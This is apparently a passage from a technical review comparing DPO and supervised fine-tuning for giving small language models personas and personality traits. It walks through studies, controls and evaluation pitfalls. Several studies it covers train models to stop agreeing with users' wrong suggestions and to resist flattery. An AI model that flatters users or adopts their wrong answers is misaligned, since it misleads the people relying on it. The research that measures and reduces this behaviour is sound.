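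*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) supports the premise. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that SFT made a model's writing less coherent but DPO didn't, and they attribute the difference to DPO's reference model. They didn't train a version without it, so this explanation is untested. Geng and colleagues also obtained gains with SimPO, a preference method with no reference model, which suggests that the reference model isn't what makes contrast work.

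The argument doesn't need this premise. If DPO taught the model Hanna's reserve but damaged something else, it would still have added something that SFT hadn't, and the developer would have to decide whether the gain was worth the damage.

### Controls for the rival explanations

Even if contrast can help in principle, a particular gain after a DPO stage may have another cause, and each likely alternative can be tested with a control.

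| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More training steps | Continued SFT, with as much computation as the DPO stage |
| An extra stage of any kind | DPO-only, compared with SFT-only of the same length |
| More data | Continued SFT on the new prompts and their chosen responses |
| Better chosen responses | SFT on the chosen responses alone, from the same starting model |
| Cleaner format | SFT on the chosen responses alone, with format errors counted separately |

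DPO uses more computation per step than SFT because it processes two responses for each one that SFT processes, and it also needs the reference model's probabilities for both. If a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, SFT uses the equivalent of 3 forward passes per example. DPO uses 8 per pair, or 6 if the developer computes the reference probabilities beforehand and reuses them. With equal computation, continued SFT can therefore cover at least twice as many examples as DPO covers pairs, so DPO is more likely to outperform a control that matches only the number of steps.

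Format is a concern for personas. For example, training on Meng and Chen's truncated "Summary:" responses partly teaches the model to avoid a format unrelated to personality. Meng and Chen score their models before training, after SFT and after a further DPO stage, but they have no continued-SFT arm, and most persona studies also lack these controls. The studies that include them mostly cover other tasks.

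### The same chosen responses, with and without the rejected ones

Zhou and colleagues used the task closest to personality, which was rewriting how a person explains a bad event. For example, "this failure proves I'm worthless" becomes an account that blames the circumstances. This resembles persona training because it changes a habit of thought and keeps the content, although the model isn't playing a character.

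They sampled several rewrites from the model, had an LLM judge score them, and kept the best and worst as a pair. They then trained DeepSeek-R1-8B with either SFT on the best rewrites or DPO on the pairs, using the same settings. Another judge rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Quality of the rewrite | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to a healthier explanation | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
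| Avoids catastrophising | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Constructive coping | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.21 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.82 |

DPO's gains on the first three qualities were 2.8 to 6.3 times as large as SFT's. Both methods used the same chosen responses and neither had a second training stage, so these factors can't explain the difference.

The comparison still favours DPO in two ways. First, identical settings may suit one method better, and tuning SFT separately might have narrowed the gap. Second, the chosen rewrites came from the model itself, so it had little new to learn from them through SFT. Geng and colleagues saw the same thing with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. SFT on the model's own responses lowered its average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO with those responses preferred over a weaker model's raised it slightly, to 64.3.

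Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and SFT usually did better. They wanted models to stop agreeing with users who suggest a wrong answer. They asked the model each question twice, once plainly and once with a suggestion such as "I like answer A". SFT trained the model to give the same answer with the suggestion as it had given without it. DPO used that answer as the chosen response and the model's original answer to the question with the suggestion as the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model didn't adopt the user's wrong answer.

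| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |

DPO did clearly better than supervised fine-tuning on the 2-billion-parameter model but worse on the other four, and it made Gemini worse than before training. Neither method changed accuracy on the plain questions by more than 2 points. The confidence intervals are about ±1 point, but they reflect only the sample of test questions, and repeating the training could change the scores by more than that.

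The preference pairs may explain part of DPO's poor results. When a model resists a suggestion, its two replies give the same answer and differ only in wording, so the pair doesn't teach resistance. Gemini already resisted 86% of the time, so many of its pairs may have been like this. SFT doesn't have this problem, since the plain answer is a good example whether or not the model resisted. Persona pairs carry the same risk if the developer generates the rejected replies by removing Hanna's description from the prompt, because models often made the same choice with and without a persona in the decision tests.

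### DPO after SFT, or simply more SFT

Feng and Yang (2026) compared SFT-only, DPO-only and staged training on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
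| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

They ran each recipe once, so they don't treat the differences as statistically significant. With about 40,000 test questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.15 points, nearly as large as the staged recipe's 0.18-point lead over SFT.

The task also makes DPO and SFT almost the same. The model gives each label a score, z₁ for the correct one and z₂ for the wrong one, and the probability of the correct label is σ(z₁ − z₂). The SFT loss is therefore −log σ(z₁ − z₂). Feng and Yang print their DPO loss without a reference model. With two labels, log P(correct) − log P(wrong) equals z₁ − z₂, so that loss is −log σ(β(z₁ − z₂)), which is the SFT loss with the scores multiplied by β. If their code matches the printed formula, the DPO stage was continued SFT with rescaled scores and a lower learning rate, and we would expect DPO-only to do nearly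 as well as SFT, as it did. A persona reply has countless alternatives instead of one, so the equivalence doesn't apply to persona training.

In their other, open-ended task, the model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Two of the three ways of building the pairs raised a text-overlap score of about 42, by 0.19 and 0.28 points, and the third left it unchanged. The SFT model's score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.28, so these gains could easily be chance. There were 65 to 325 pairs, which is very few even for a model of this size.

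Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to solve reasoning problems by writing programs for a logic solver and correcting them using its feedback. SFT used complete records of successful attempts, and DPO paired successful records with failed or poorly supported ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they also ran the most important control for a staged recipe, replacing the DPO stage with more SFT that used the same amount of computation. The table gives percentages for 1,000 hard problems, with four attempts at each.

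| Training | Attempts correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

DPO raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts by 3 points, but more SFT (last row) raised it by just as much. DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore added nothing on this measure, which is the nearest one here to a persona that stays consistent when the same question comes up again.

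DPO did slightly better on the other two measures. More SFT may have narrowed the range of approaches the model tried, so that it repeated its successes more reliably but solved fewer problems overall. But with 1,000 problems and one run of each recipe, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

Pan and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison at 8 billion parameters, because they gave continued SFT the same best responses that ordinary DPO used as its chosen ones. These are the scores with UltraFeedback prompts:

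| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Continued SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best preferred to worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best preferred to high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |

Continued SFT gained 23.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.8 for the better DPO run. It achieved about two thirds of DPO's gain in truthfulness and none of its gain in instruction following. DPO therefore helped on those two measures, but a developer who looked only at the judge's scores for open-ended answers would have credited DPO with an improvement that came almost entirely from better examples.

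Across these studies, DPO's advantage over SFT on the same chosen responses was clearest when those responses were no better than what the model could already write, as with the weak responses in Geng and colleagues' experiments and the model's own rewrites in Zhou and colleagues'. When the chosen responses were much better than the model's usual output, SFT captured most of the benefit on open-ended answers. Irpan and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, except for those from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Their chosen answers came from the model itself, but they were better than what it wrote when a user suggested a wrong answer, so the model could still learn from SFT.

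If the pattern holds for personas, DPO is more likely to help when Hanna's good replies are the best of the small model's own than when they come from a much stronger model. A developer who used the stronger model's replies should try more SFT before crediting DPO with any gain.

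## DPO and SFT in persona studies

Studies that train personas into small models disagree about DPO. Besides *PsyAgent*, two added DPO after SFT and measured a further gain, but neither compared DPO with more SFT. Two others used DPO and SFT as alternatives and reached opposite conclusions about how well DPO shapes a model's writing. Much of the disagreement comes from the preference pairs, because the rejected responses have different flaws in each study.

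### DPO after SFT

In *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to play ordinary people in everyday scenes. They wrote 1,000 personas from blog posts. In one scene, an anxious young dancer is at the barber's and can't decide whether to cut her long hair. The tested model plays the dancer, and a larger model plays her friend and the barber. Three LLM judges score the scene from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and a fourth model settles large disagreements.

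The training data came from the same kind of scene. Shi and colleagues had many different models play the personas, then split the 50 highest-scoring scenes into 1,228 single steps for SFT. For DPO, they looked for cases where two models had played the same persona but scored very differently. The 50 cases with the widest gaps gave 665 pairs of steps.

SFT raised the average score by 22% over the untuned model, and SFT followed by DPO raised it by 28%, so SFT alone produced almost four fifths of the gain. This fits the better-controlled studies, where SFT produced most of the gain if the chosen responses were much better than the model's own. The top-scoring scenes probably were much better than the model's own responses.

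DPO's share of the gain, about 5% over the SFT model, was also uneven. Interaction richness rose by 16% and adaptability by 15%. If the 5% is an average of the eight percentage gains, the other six scores, which include personality and behavioural accuracy, rose by about 2% on average. DPO seems to have done more to make the characters lively than to make them match their descriptions.

The judges that marked this test had also selected the training data, so some of the improvement may reflect their particular tastes. They are not a perfect guide to human opinion. Their combined scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings from four graduate students, barely higher than the 0.67 of the best single judge. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran their models on two outside benchmarks. One was PersonaGym, which includes the two tasks about actions described earlier:

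| PersonaGym task | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action | 3.13 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Action justification | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.88 |
| Linguistic habits | 3.13 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Persona consistency | 3.75 | 3.88 | 4.25 |

SFT improved the model's choice of action. DPO did not improve it further, but it did improve the model's explanations of actions, manner of speaking and consistency. One would expect this if the replies in preference pairs mostly differ in wording and seldom in the action chosen.

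These numbers are weak evidence, though. All twelve are multiples of one eighth before rounding, as they would be if each score averaged only eight ratings. If so, DPO's gain in persona consistency is a total of three extra points across eight answers. On the other benchmark, RoleBench, the win rate rose from 28.6% after SFT to 37.1% after DPO, which matches 10 and 13 wins out of 35. Both results favour DPO, which is some evidence that it helps, but a few different answers could have erased the gap.

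The tuned model also outscored GPT-4.1 on Shi and colleagues' own test but trailed it on PersonaGym, with an overall score of 4.09 against 4.28. It had probably learned some habits that only the original judges rated highly.

The other staged comparison, in Zhu's (2026) *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, used a smaller model and a narrower task. Zhu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters, including the Monkey King, Sun Wukong. The model writes a plan for the rewrite, then the line itself. The SFT data contained 8,272 pairs of neutral and rewritten sentences.

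To make the rejected responses for DPO, Zhu deleted the character's typical words from the prompt and ran the SFT model again. The model returned lines with the right meaning but little personality. This is a careful way to build pairs, since the chosen and rejected lines have the same meaning and differ mainly in style.

The two responses in a pair began with different plans, so DPO could separate them without teaching the model anything about the final line. Zhu therefore copied the chosen response's plan into the rejected one. Identical opening words cancel in the DPO loss, so only the rewritten line could then affect training.

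The table compares four versions of the model. The style score measures similarity to the character's usual lines. Valid style is the same score, except that a rewrite gets zero if it changes the original meaning too much. An LLM judge rated how well each line suited the character, and five people rated how natural it sounded, both on a scale of 1 to 5. Dashes mark combinations without a rating.

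| Training | Style | Valid style | Persona (LLM judge) | Naturalness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, no plan | 0.580 | 0.537 | 3.80 | 2.60 |
| SFT with plans | 0.656 | 0.610 | 2.79 | – |
| SFT with plans, then ordinary DPO | 0.731 | 0.610 | – | – |
| SFT with plans, then DPO with shared plans | 0.730 | 0.632 | 3.14 | 2.83 |

Both kinds of DPO raised the style score by about 0.07. With ordinary DPO, the gain disappeared once the check on meaning was applied. The model ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, and its margin kept growing long afterwards, but its valid rewrites were no better than before. With shared plans, a gain of 0.022 remained after the check. This is a small improvement on a test set of 150 sentences, and Zhu's significance tests compare the final model with other baselines, not with the SFT model from which DPO started.

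The implicit reward of the chosen responses also fell during DPO. Zhu attributes this to the similarity of the two responses in each pair, the condition under which likelihood displacement tends to appear.

The judge's persona scores are harder to explain, because DPO raised the score from 2.79 to 3.14 but plain SFT, the simplest method, reached 3.80. Zhu suggests that planning makes the lines sound deliberate, while plain SFT picks up a character's overall manner. The human raters disagreed at least in part, since they found the DPO model's lines more natural than plain SFT's. However, naturalness is a slightly different measure from persona, since a line can sound natural without sounding like Sun Wukong.

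The judge also gave its highest persona score, 4.92, to GLM-4.7, a much larger prompted model that filled its lines with the characters' favourite vocabulary and often changed the meaning. A bias towards obvious catchphrases would explain that score, but not the score for plain SFT, which had the least recognisable style. DPO improved on its own starting point here, but the full recipe beats simple imitation on some measures and not on others.

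### DPO or SFT on the same trait

Li and colleagues compared DPO and SFT directly, using the BIG5-CHAT dialogues to train Llama-3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The dataset has 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each Big Five trait, divided equally between high and low levels. To create it, the researchers first trained smaller models on Facebook posts by people who had taken a personality test, then used those models to steer a larger one as it generated the replies.

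For DPO, the rejected reply expresses the opposite level of the same trait. If the target is high openness and a friend suggests an evening in, the chosen reply might propose snacks to make it more fun, while the rejected one asks to stick to the plan. Swapping the two replies gives a pair for low openness.

The next table, calculated from their IPIP-NEO-120 results, shows the gap between the average answers of the high-trait and low-trait personas. The largest possible gap is 4. "Prompt" means an untrained model with a one-line instruction that names the trait and level.

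| Trait | 8B prompt | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 70B prompt | 70B SFT | 70B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Extraversion | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Agreeableness | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

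Li and colleagues see no substantial difference between SFT and DPO on the questionnaires, and the averages support this. Their other main finding, that training beats prompting, is clear for the 70-billion-parameter model but mostly disappears for the 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, a one-line instruction separated the personas on this questionnaire as well as either training method did. On the Big Five Inventory, a shorter test with 44 items, only DPO did better than prompting, with an average gap of 3.1 compared with 2.8 for both prompting and SFT.

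Although the averages were equal at 8 billion parameters, DPO produced a wider gap than SFT on four traits and almost none on neuroticism, where the persona meant to be anxious scored 3.8 and the one meant to be calm scored 3.7. On the Big Five Inventory, the same two personas scored 3.5 and 1.1. The calm persona's scores differ so much between the two questionnaires that either it hasn't acquired a stable trait or one of the questionnaires isn't measuring the trait properly.

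Every target in these tests was an extreme, so neither test could penalise DPO for overshooting a more moderate target like Hanna's.

Two further tests hint that DPO does exaggerate. In the first, the models replied to people in new scenarios, and a classifier judged which trait level each reply expressed. DPO's replies matched the intended level significantly more often, while SFT did about as well as prompting. This is the best result for DPO in the study, but the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the models that steered the training dialogues. It was therefore likely to detect any features DPO had amplified, including ones a human reader might not associate with the trait.

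In the second test, Li and colleagues examined how the traits correlated with each other. In people, openness correlates only weakly with extraversion (0.17 in a sample of 619,000 questionnaires). Among the trained personas, the correlation was 0.57 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO. Across all pairs of traits, SFT was closest to the human pattern, with a distance of 1.55, against 2.06 for DPO and 2.10 for prompting. These correlations are rough because they rest on a handful of personas, but the higher correlation after DPO makes sense. If open people's replies in the data also sound a little more sociable, a method that amplifies the contrast between open and closed replies will amplify the sociability too.

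Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, viewed DPO much less favourably. They tried to make models express emotions and Big Five traits through prompting, SFT, DPO and direct changes to their internal activations. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, but the trends for emotions were similar in two 4-billion-parameter models and one 70-billion-parameter model.

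For emotions, DPO did worst on most tasks. In the representative runs, the model expressed the intended emotion in 58% of free-text answers after DPO and 74% after SFT. When asked to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one 34% of the time after DPO and 47% after SFT. Prompting with a few examples did better than both, at 85% for free-text answers and 100% for the list. More SFT strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly, while more DPO changed the results unpredictably and made the text worse.

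The two runs used different data, so the comparison is weaker evidence against DPO than it looks. The SFT examples came from a set of everyday sentences, each with a neutral and an emotional version. The DPO run used posts that people had labelled by emotion. An angry post and a joyful post by different people are likely to differ in subject, length and vocabulary as well as in emotion, and DPO trains on all of those differences. Zhu's rewrites kept the meaning fixed, which gave DPO much less opportunity to learn unintended differences.

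Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured extraversion in three ways. SFT and DPO both did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly on a test of writing style and on situational questions, where the model describes what it would do and GPT-4o rates the answer. A developer who used only the questionnaire would have thought that both methods worked.

The likely reason is again the data, since a model seems to learn a trait best for the kind of text it was trained on. Their personality dataset consists of statements that reflect a trait or its absence, which closely resemble questionnaire items. Li and colleagues trained on dialogue, and DPO's advantage appeared in dialogue.

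Prompting with a few examples also had a weakness, because the model gave the most extraverted answer possible to nearly every situational question. This expresses the trait strongly but would make a character tiresome.

### DPO before SFT, and DPO with different pairs

Open Character Training reverses the usual order by applying DPO before SFT. DPO introduces the character by moving the model towards a teacher model's in-character responses. SFT then adds detail to the character by training the model on text in which it reflects on its own character.

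Other researchers kept DPO but changed the preference pairs. *PersoDPO* (Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally shows how closely DPO learns the difference between preferred and rejected answers. The researchers wanted a model, which they call Qwen2-5B-Instruct, to give replies that suited both a persona and the conversation. Six models answered prompts from 1,500 dialogues. The researchers trained an ordinary DPO baseline to prefer answers in a valid format to answers in an invalid one. For their own method, they built about 9,000 pairs by scoring the answers for coherence, fit with the persona, length and format.

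The baseline scored 0.29 on one measure of fit with the persona, no better than the worst untuned model in the comparison, because its training pairs had nothing to do with personas. PersoDPO scored 0.44. On a measure of contradictions with the persona, where higher is better, the baseline scored 0.06 and PersoDPO 0.18. The baseline did better than PersoDPO on one of the two coherence measures.

Afzoon and colleagues changed the pairs and also gave more weight to those with a larger gap in score. They tested the model with the same automatic measures they had used to rank the training answers, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. They didn't compare either version with SFT.

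In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) target a character that resists flattery and is trustworthy, empathetic and creative. For each prompt, they wrote one response with all these qualities and several rejected responses that each lack one. For Hanna, the preferred response would be reserved and well organised, one rejected response would be organised but outgoing, and another would be reserved but careless.

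Ordinary DPO averages the losses over the rejected responses. If the outgoing reply is easy to tell apart from the chosen response and the careless one is hard, training can lower the average mainly by improving on the easy contrast. Lag-DPO, which Wang and colleagues propose, keeps a separate weight for each quality. A pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The weight for a quality rises while its loss is above 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.43, and falls when the loss is below 0.5.

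The tested models had 8 and 4 billion parameters. LLM judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a statistical model adjusted the results for how strict each judge was and how hard each question was. The scores are log-odds, so 0 means an even chance of meeting a typical criterion and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Training | Resists flattery | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
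|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| SFT | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Lag-DPO | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 1.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| SFT | −2.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 15.2 | −3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Lag-DPO | 14.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

Ordinary DPO beat SFT on four of the eight scores and lost on the other four. It made the Llama model much more creative and much less trustworthy. It made the Qwen model almost perfectly resistant to flattery, but again less trustworthy. Lag-DPO beat SFT on seven of the eight scores. The SFT model was also trained on four other datasets, one for each quality, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective.

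A check by Wang and colleagues makes the drop in trustworthiness more believable. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, which is above the starting loss, little pushed the extra weights to grow, and Lag-DPO became almost the same as ordinary DPO. The Qwen model then scored 13.5, −4.1, 3.2 and 1.8, close to its scores with ordinary DPO. Trustworthiness fell in both of these nearly equivalent runs, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain the drop. Lag-DPO does need tuning, however, because with a threshold of 0 all four scores were well below those of the default setting.

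In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) use DPO for a different purpose, to make the model sound natural after a first stage has taught it the personality. In that first stage, a small network turns five trait levels, each from 0 to 100, into 64 vectors that precede the prompt. The researchers train this network to imitate about 46,000 dialogue examples and to give matching questionnaire answers. The resulting model expresses traits strongly but sounds unnatural before DPO.

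To build the pairs, the model writes five candidate utterances for each of 200 random profiles and a topic. A 70-billion-parameter judge scores each candidate's naturalness and estimates the personality it expresses. The candidate's reward is its naturalness minus its trait error. For example, a candidate with a naturalness of 80 and an error of 30 gets 50, while one with a naturalness of 70 and an error of 10 gets 60. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

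This solves a problem with opposite-level pairs. If Hanna's target is 20, a candidate that sounds like a 20 has a smaller error than one that sounds like a 0, so a candidate that goes too far scores worse. The model also generates all the candidates itself, which is the situation where DPO had its clearest advantage over SFT in the controlled studies.

In the evaluation, two copies of a model with different profiles talked for ten turns, and judges guessed which had more of a given trait. With Llama-3-8B, three LLM judges were right 75% of the time for FATE-5 and 64% for prompting. They also rated FATE-5's dialogues as slightly more natural, 43 against 39 out of 100. Human raters were also right more often for FATE-5 (79% against 73%), but they rated prompting's dialogues as more natural, 74 against 68. These scores are for both stages together, so they don't show how much DPO repaired.

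### What the pairs and the judges explain

The table covers the studies that compared some form of DPO with SFT.

| Study | Model | What the rejected response gets wrong | DPO compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Lower overall quality in the same role | After SFT, adds about 5%, mostly in richness and adaptability |
| Zhu | Qwen3-1.7B | Right meaning, bland style | After SFT, raises valid style from 0.610 to 0.632 |
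| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B | Opposite level of the trait | Equal on questionnaires, better in new dialogues |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Lacks the target emotion or trait | Worse on most emotion tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B | Fails on one of four qualities | Ordinary DPO better on 4 of 8 scores, Lag-DPO on 7 of 8 |

DPO tends to improve whatever differs between the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with bland rejected lines improved style, pairs with opposite trait levels improved the separation between extremes, and pairs that differed in overall quality produced richer scenes. None of these studies built pairs that keep a character's voice the same and change only the choice, so it is unsurprising that the one score for choosing an action, in PersonaGym, didn't change after DPO. The phone-agent study came closer to such pairs,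 and DPO helped there only after the researchers gave more weight to the steps where the two users' choices differed.

Model size explains less of the disagreement. Three of the five studies used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and DPO looked good in one, poor in another and erratic in the third.

Judges can favour DPO over SFT in a way that a second benchmark won't always reveal. SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the top-scoring examples, including features that didn't affect the judge's scores. DPO trains on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring responses, so it concentrates on the features that affected the scores. If the judge gives vivid language higher scores, DPO will make the model's language more vivid, and a second judge with the same preference will also score it highly.

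Human ratings are the obvious way to check these results, but few are available. Zhu's raters did not see the SFT model from which DPO started, and Shi and colleagues used people to validate their judges, not to compare the tuned models. In Cho and colleagues' test, human raters reversed a 4-point difference in naturalness between two methods, and the gain that Shi and colleagues credit to DPO is about as small.

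## Why the gain might depend on model size

In PsyAgent, the 1-billion-parameter model gained more from training than the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that DPO helps smaller models more. This could mean that DPO adds more points, removes a larger share of the remaining error, or accounts for a larger share of the total gain. PsyAgent's figures support the first two interpretations and contradict the third.

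Meng and Chen scored both models on the personality questionnaire before training, after SFT and after a further DPO stage. The 1-billion-parameter model's ProfileAcc rose from 50.12 to 55.63 with SFT and to 58.21 with DPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.89 to 71.45 with SFT and to 72.37 with DPO.

| Measure | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Points added by SFT | 5.51 | 0.56 |
| Points added by DPO | 2.58 | 0.92 |
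| Share of the error left after SFT that DPO removed | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| DPO's share of the total gain | 32% | 62% |

DPO accounts for a larger share of the gain in the 3-billion-parameter model because SFT improved that model so little. SFT added almost ten times as many points to the smaller model as to the larger one, while DPO added less than three times as many. SFT accounts for three quarters of the difference between the two models' total gains.

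Ganguly and colleagues saw a similar split in their logic-solver models. The total gain in problems solved on all four attempts fell from 27.7 points at 4 billion parameters to 0.9 at 27 billion, but DPO's contribution stayed between 1.1 and 2.5 points.

Meng and Chen give no intervals for the gains from SFT and DPO. For a related comparison, with and without PsyAgent, their intervals are about ±1.2 points for the smaller model and ±0.9 for the larger. If the DPO gains are equally uncertain, the 1.7-point difference between them has an interval of ±1.5 points, which barely excludes zero. This interval accounts only for the choice of test personas, and repeating the training could change the result further.

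### Room to improve

The smaller model started lower, so it had more room to improve, but this may not fully explain its larger gain. The comparison with and without PsyAgent sets an untrained model with a plain prompt against a trained one with a structured prompt. The smaller model gained 11.69 points, or 23% of its starting error, and the larger one gained 0.93, or 3%. If the starting point were the only reason for the difference, training might have removed about the same share of each model's error.

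Although the larger model gained little, its score still depended on the content of its prompt. When Meng and Chen removed the persona's background from the structured prompt, the score fell from 72.18 to 55.21.

A better explanation is that some points are much easier to gain than others. A model that returned 50 for every trait would score 70 without using any information about the persona. The 1-billion-parameter model starts with a score of 50, so it could gain 20 points just by giving less extreme answers. The 3-billion-parameter model starts at about 71, already above the level such answers can reach.

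A model that always gave the same answer could reproduce the smaller model's whole improvement if that answer changed between training stages. Always answering 100 would score 50, always answering 92 would score about 55, and always answering 88 would score 58. These are close to the smaller model's actual scores before training, after SFT and after DPO, respectively. Always answering 82 would score 62, about the same as the smaller model with the full PsyAgent method.

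The cosine similarities also support this. A completely flat profile would average 0.84, and the smaller model's similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.81 with PsyAgent, although its ProfileAcc rose by 11.69 points. Its answers moved closer to the targets on average, but its pattern of high and low traits matched theirs no better than before.

The smaller model's answers weren't constant, so it may have learned something about the personas too. But much of its advantage in ProfileAcc could come from moderation, and the same improvement might add little to its score on another test.

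### The same method on other tests

Meng and Chen also tested four models on all 200 PersonaGym personas, with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. They replaced each persona's original description with a structured card covering its traits, background and behaviour in different situations. They did the same on ConvAI2, a set of human conversations in which each speaker has a short persona. One of ConvAI2's scores, Hits@1, is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the real next reply first.

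| Model | PersonaGym before | PersonaGym gain (95% interval) | Hits@1 before | Hits@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.13 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.41 | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.47 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.63 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | 28.4 | 0.8 |

The two smallest models gained almost the same amount on PersonaGym, but their ProfileAcc gains differed by a factor of more than twelve. This would be expected if the large gap in ProfileAcc came mostly from less extreme questionnaire answers. However, according to the paper, only the persona description changed in the PersonaGym test, so the gap may also have shrunk because the test left out the effect of training. For the same reason, these results can't show whether DPO helps small models more.

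On both benchmarks, the smaller the model, the more it gained from a better description. Four models would fall in that order by chance only once in 24 times. But each larger model also had a higher starting score, so either size or starting score could explain the pattern.

### Larger models that start lower

ProfileAcc could separate the two explanations, because larger untrained models often score lower on it. Among the Llama models, the score rises from 50 at 1 billion parameters to 71 at 3 billion, then falls to 66 at 8 billion and 64 at 70 billion. Gemma scores 71 at 4 billion, 64 at 12 billion and 66 at 27 billion. Vicuna's score instead rises from 61 at 7 billion to 73 at 13 billion.

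The PsyAgent comparison therefore paired the lowest-scoring Llama model with the highest-scoring one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama should gain more than the 3-billion-parameter one if a low starting score produces a large gain, but less if small size does. Meng and Chen don't report a ProfileAcc for a trained 8-billion-parameter model, so this prediction remains untested.

They suggest several reasons why larger models score lower. These models may fall back on an assistant's manner, be more sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt, and write longer, more qualified self-descriptions in which the traits are harder to detect.

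Another possible explanation is that large models exaggerate the personas. Llama-3.3-70B scores 64, with a cosine similarity of 0.70, so it isn't returning flat profiles. A model that always chose an extreme, but usually the correct one, could get similar scores. If large models do this, they understand the personas fairly well despite their low scores. Training might then raise those scores by making their answers less extreme, as it may have done for the smallest model.

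### Instruction-following and answer format

Perhaps the smaller model follows instructions less well, and any further training fixes this. In that case SFT, which comes first, should produce most of the gain. It produced 68% of the total gain for the 1-billion-parameter model, but only 38% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

Unusable answers were too rare to account for the gain. With PsyAgent, they fell only from 1.29% to 0.78% of items for the smaller model and from 0.40% to 0.29% for the larger one. A low rate of unusable answers does not go with a high score either. Vicuna-13B gave unusable answers on 1.01% of items and had the best score of any untrained model, while Llama-3.3-70B gave them on only 0.09% and scored nearly 9 points lower.

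But a model can return a valid digit and still follow instructions badly. In this test it also writes the self-description that it later uses to answer. If its description of Hanna is vague, it will have little information to use when it reaches "Take charge". Training on first-person persona passages could improve that description, and models that write poorly would benefit most.

The DPO pairs could help in the same way. Four of the five methods for making rejected responses add trait scores, add assistant-like remarks, describe the wrong scene or cut the text short. The fifth changes the persona's tone, mainly its extraversion. A small model that makes more of the first four kinds of mistake has more to learn from these pairs, even if they teach it little about personality.

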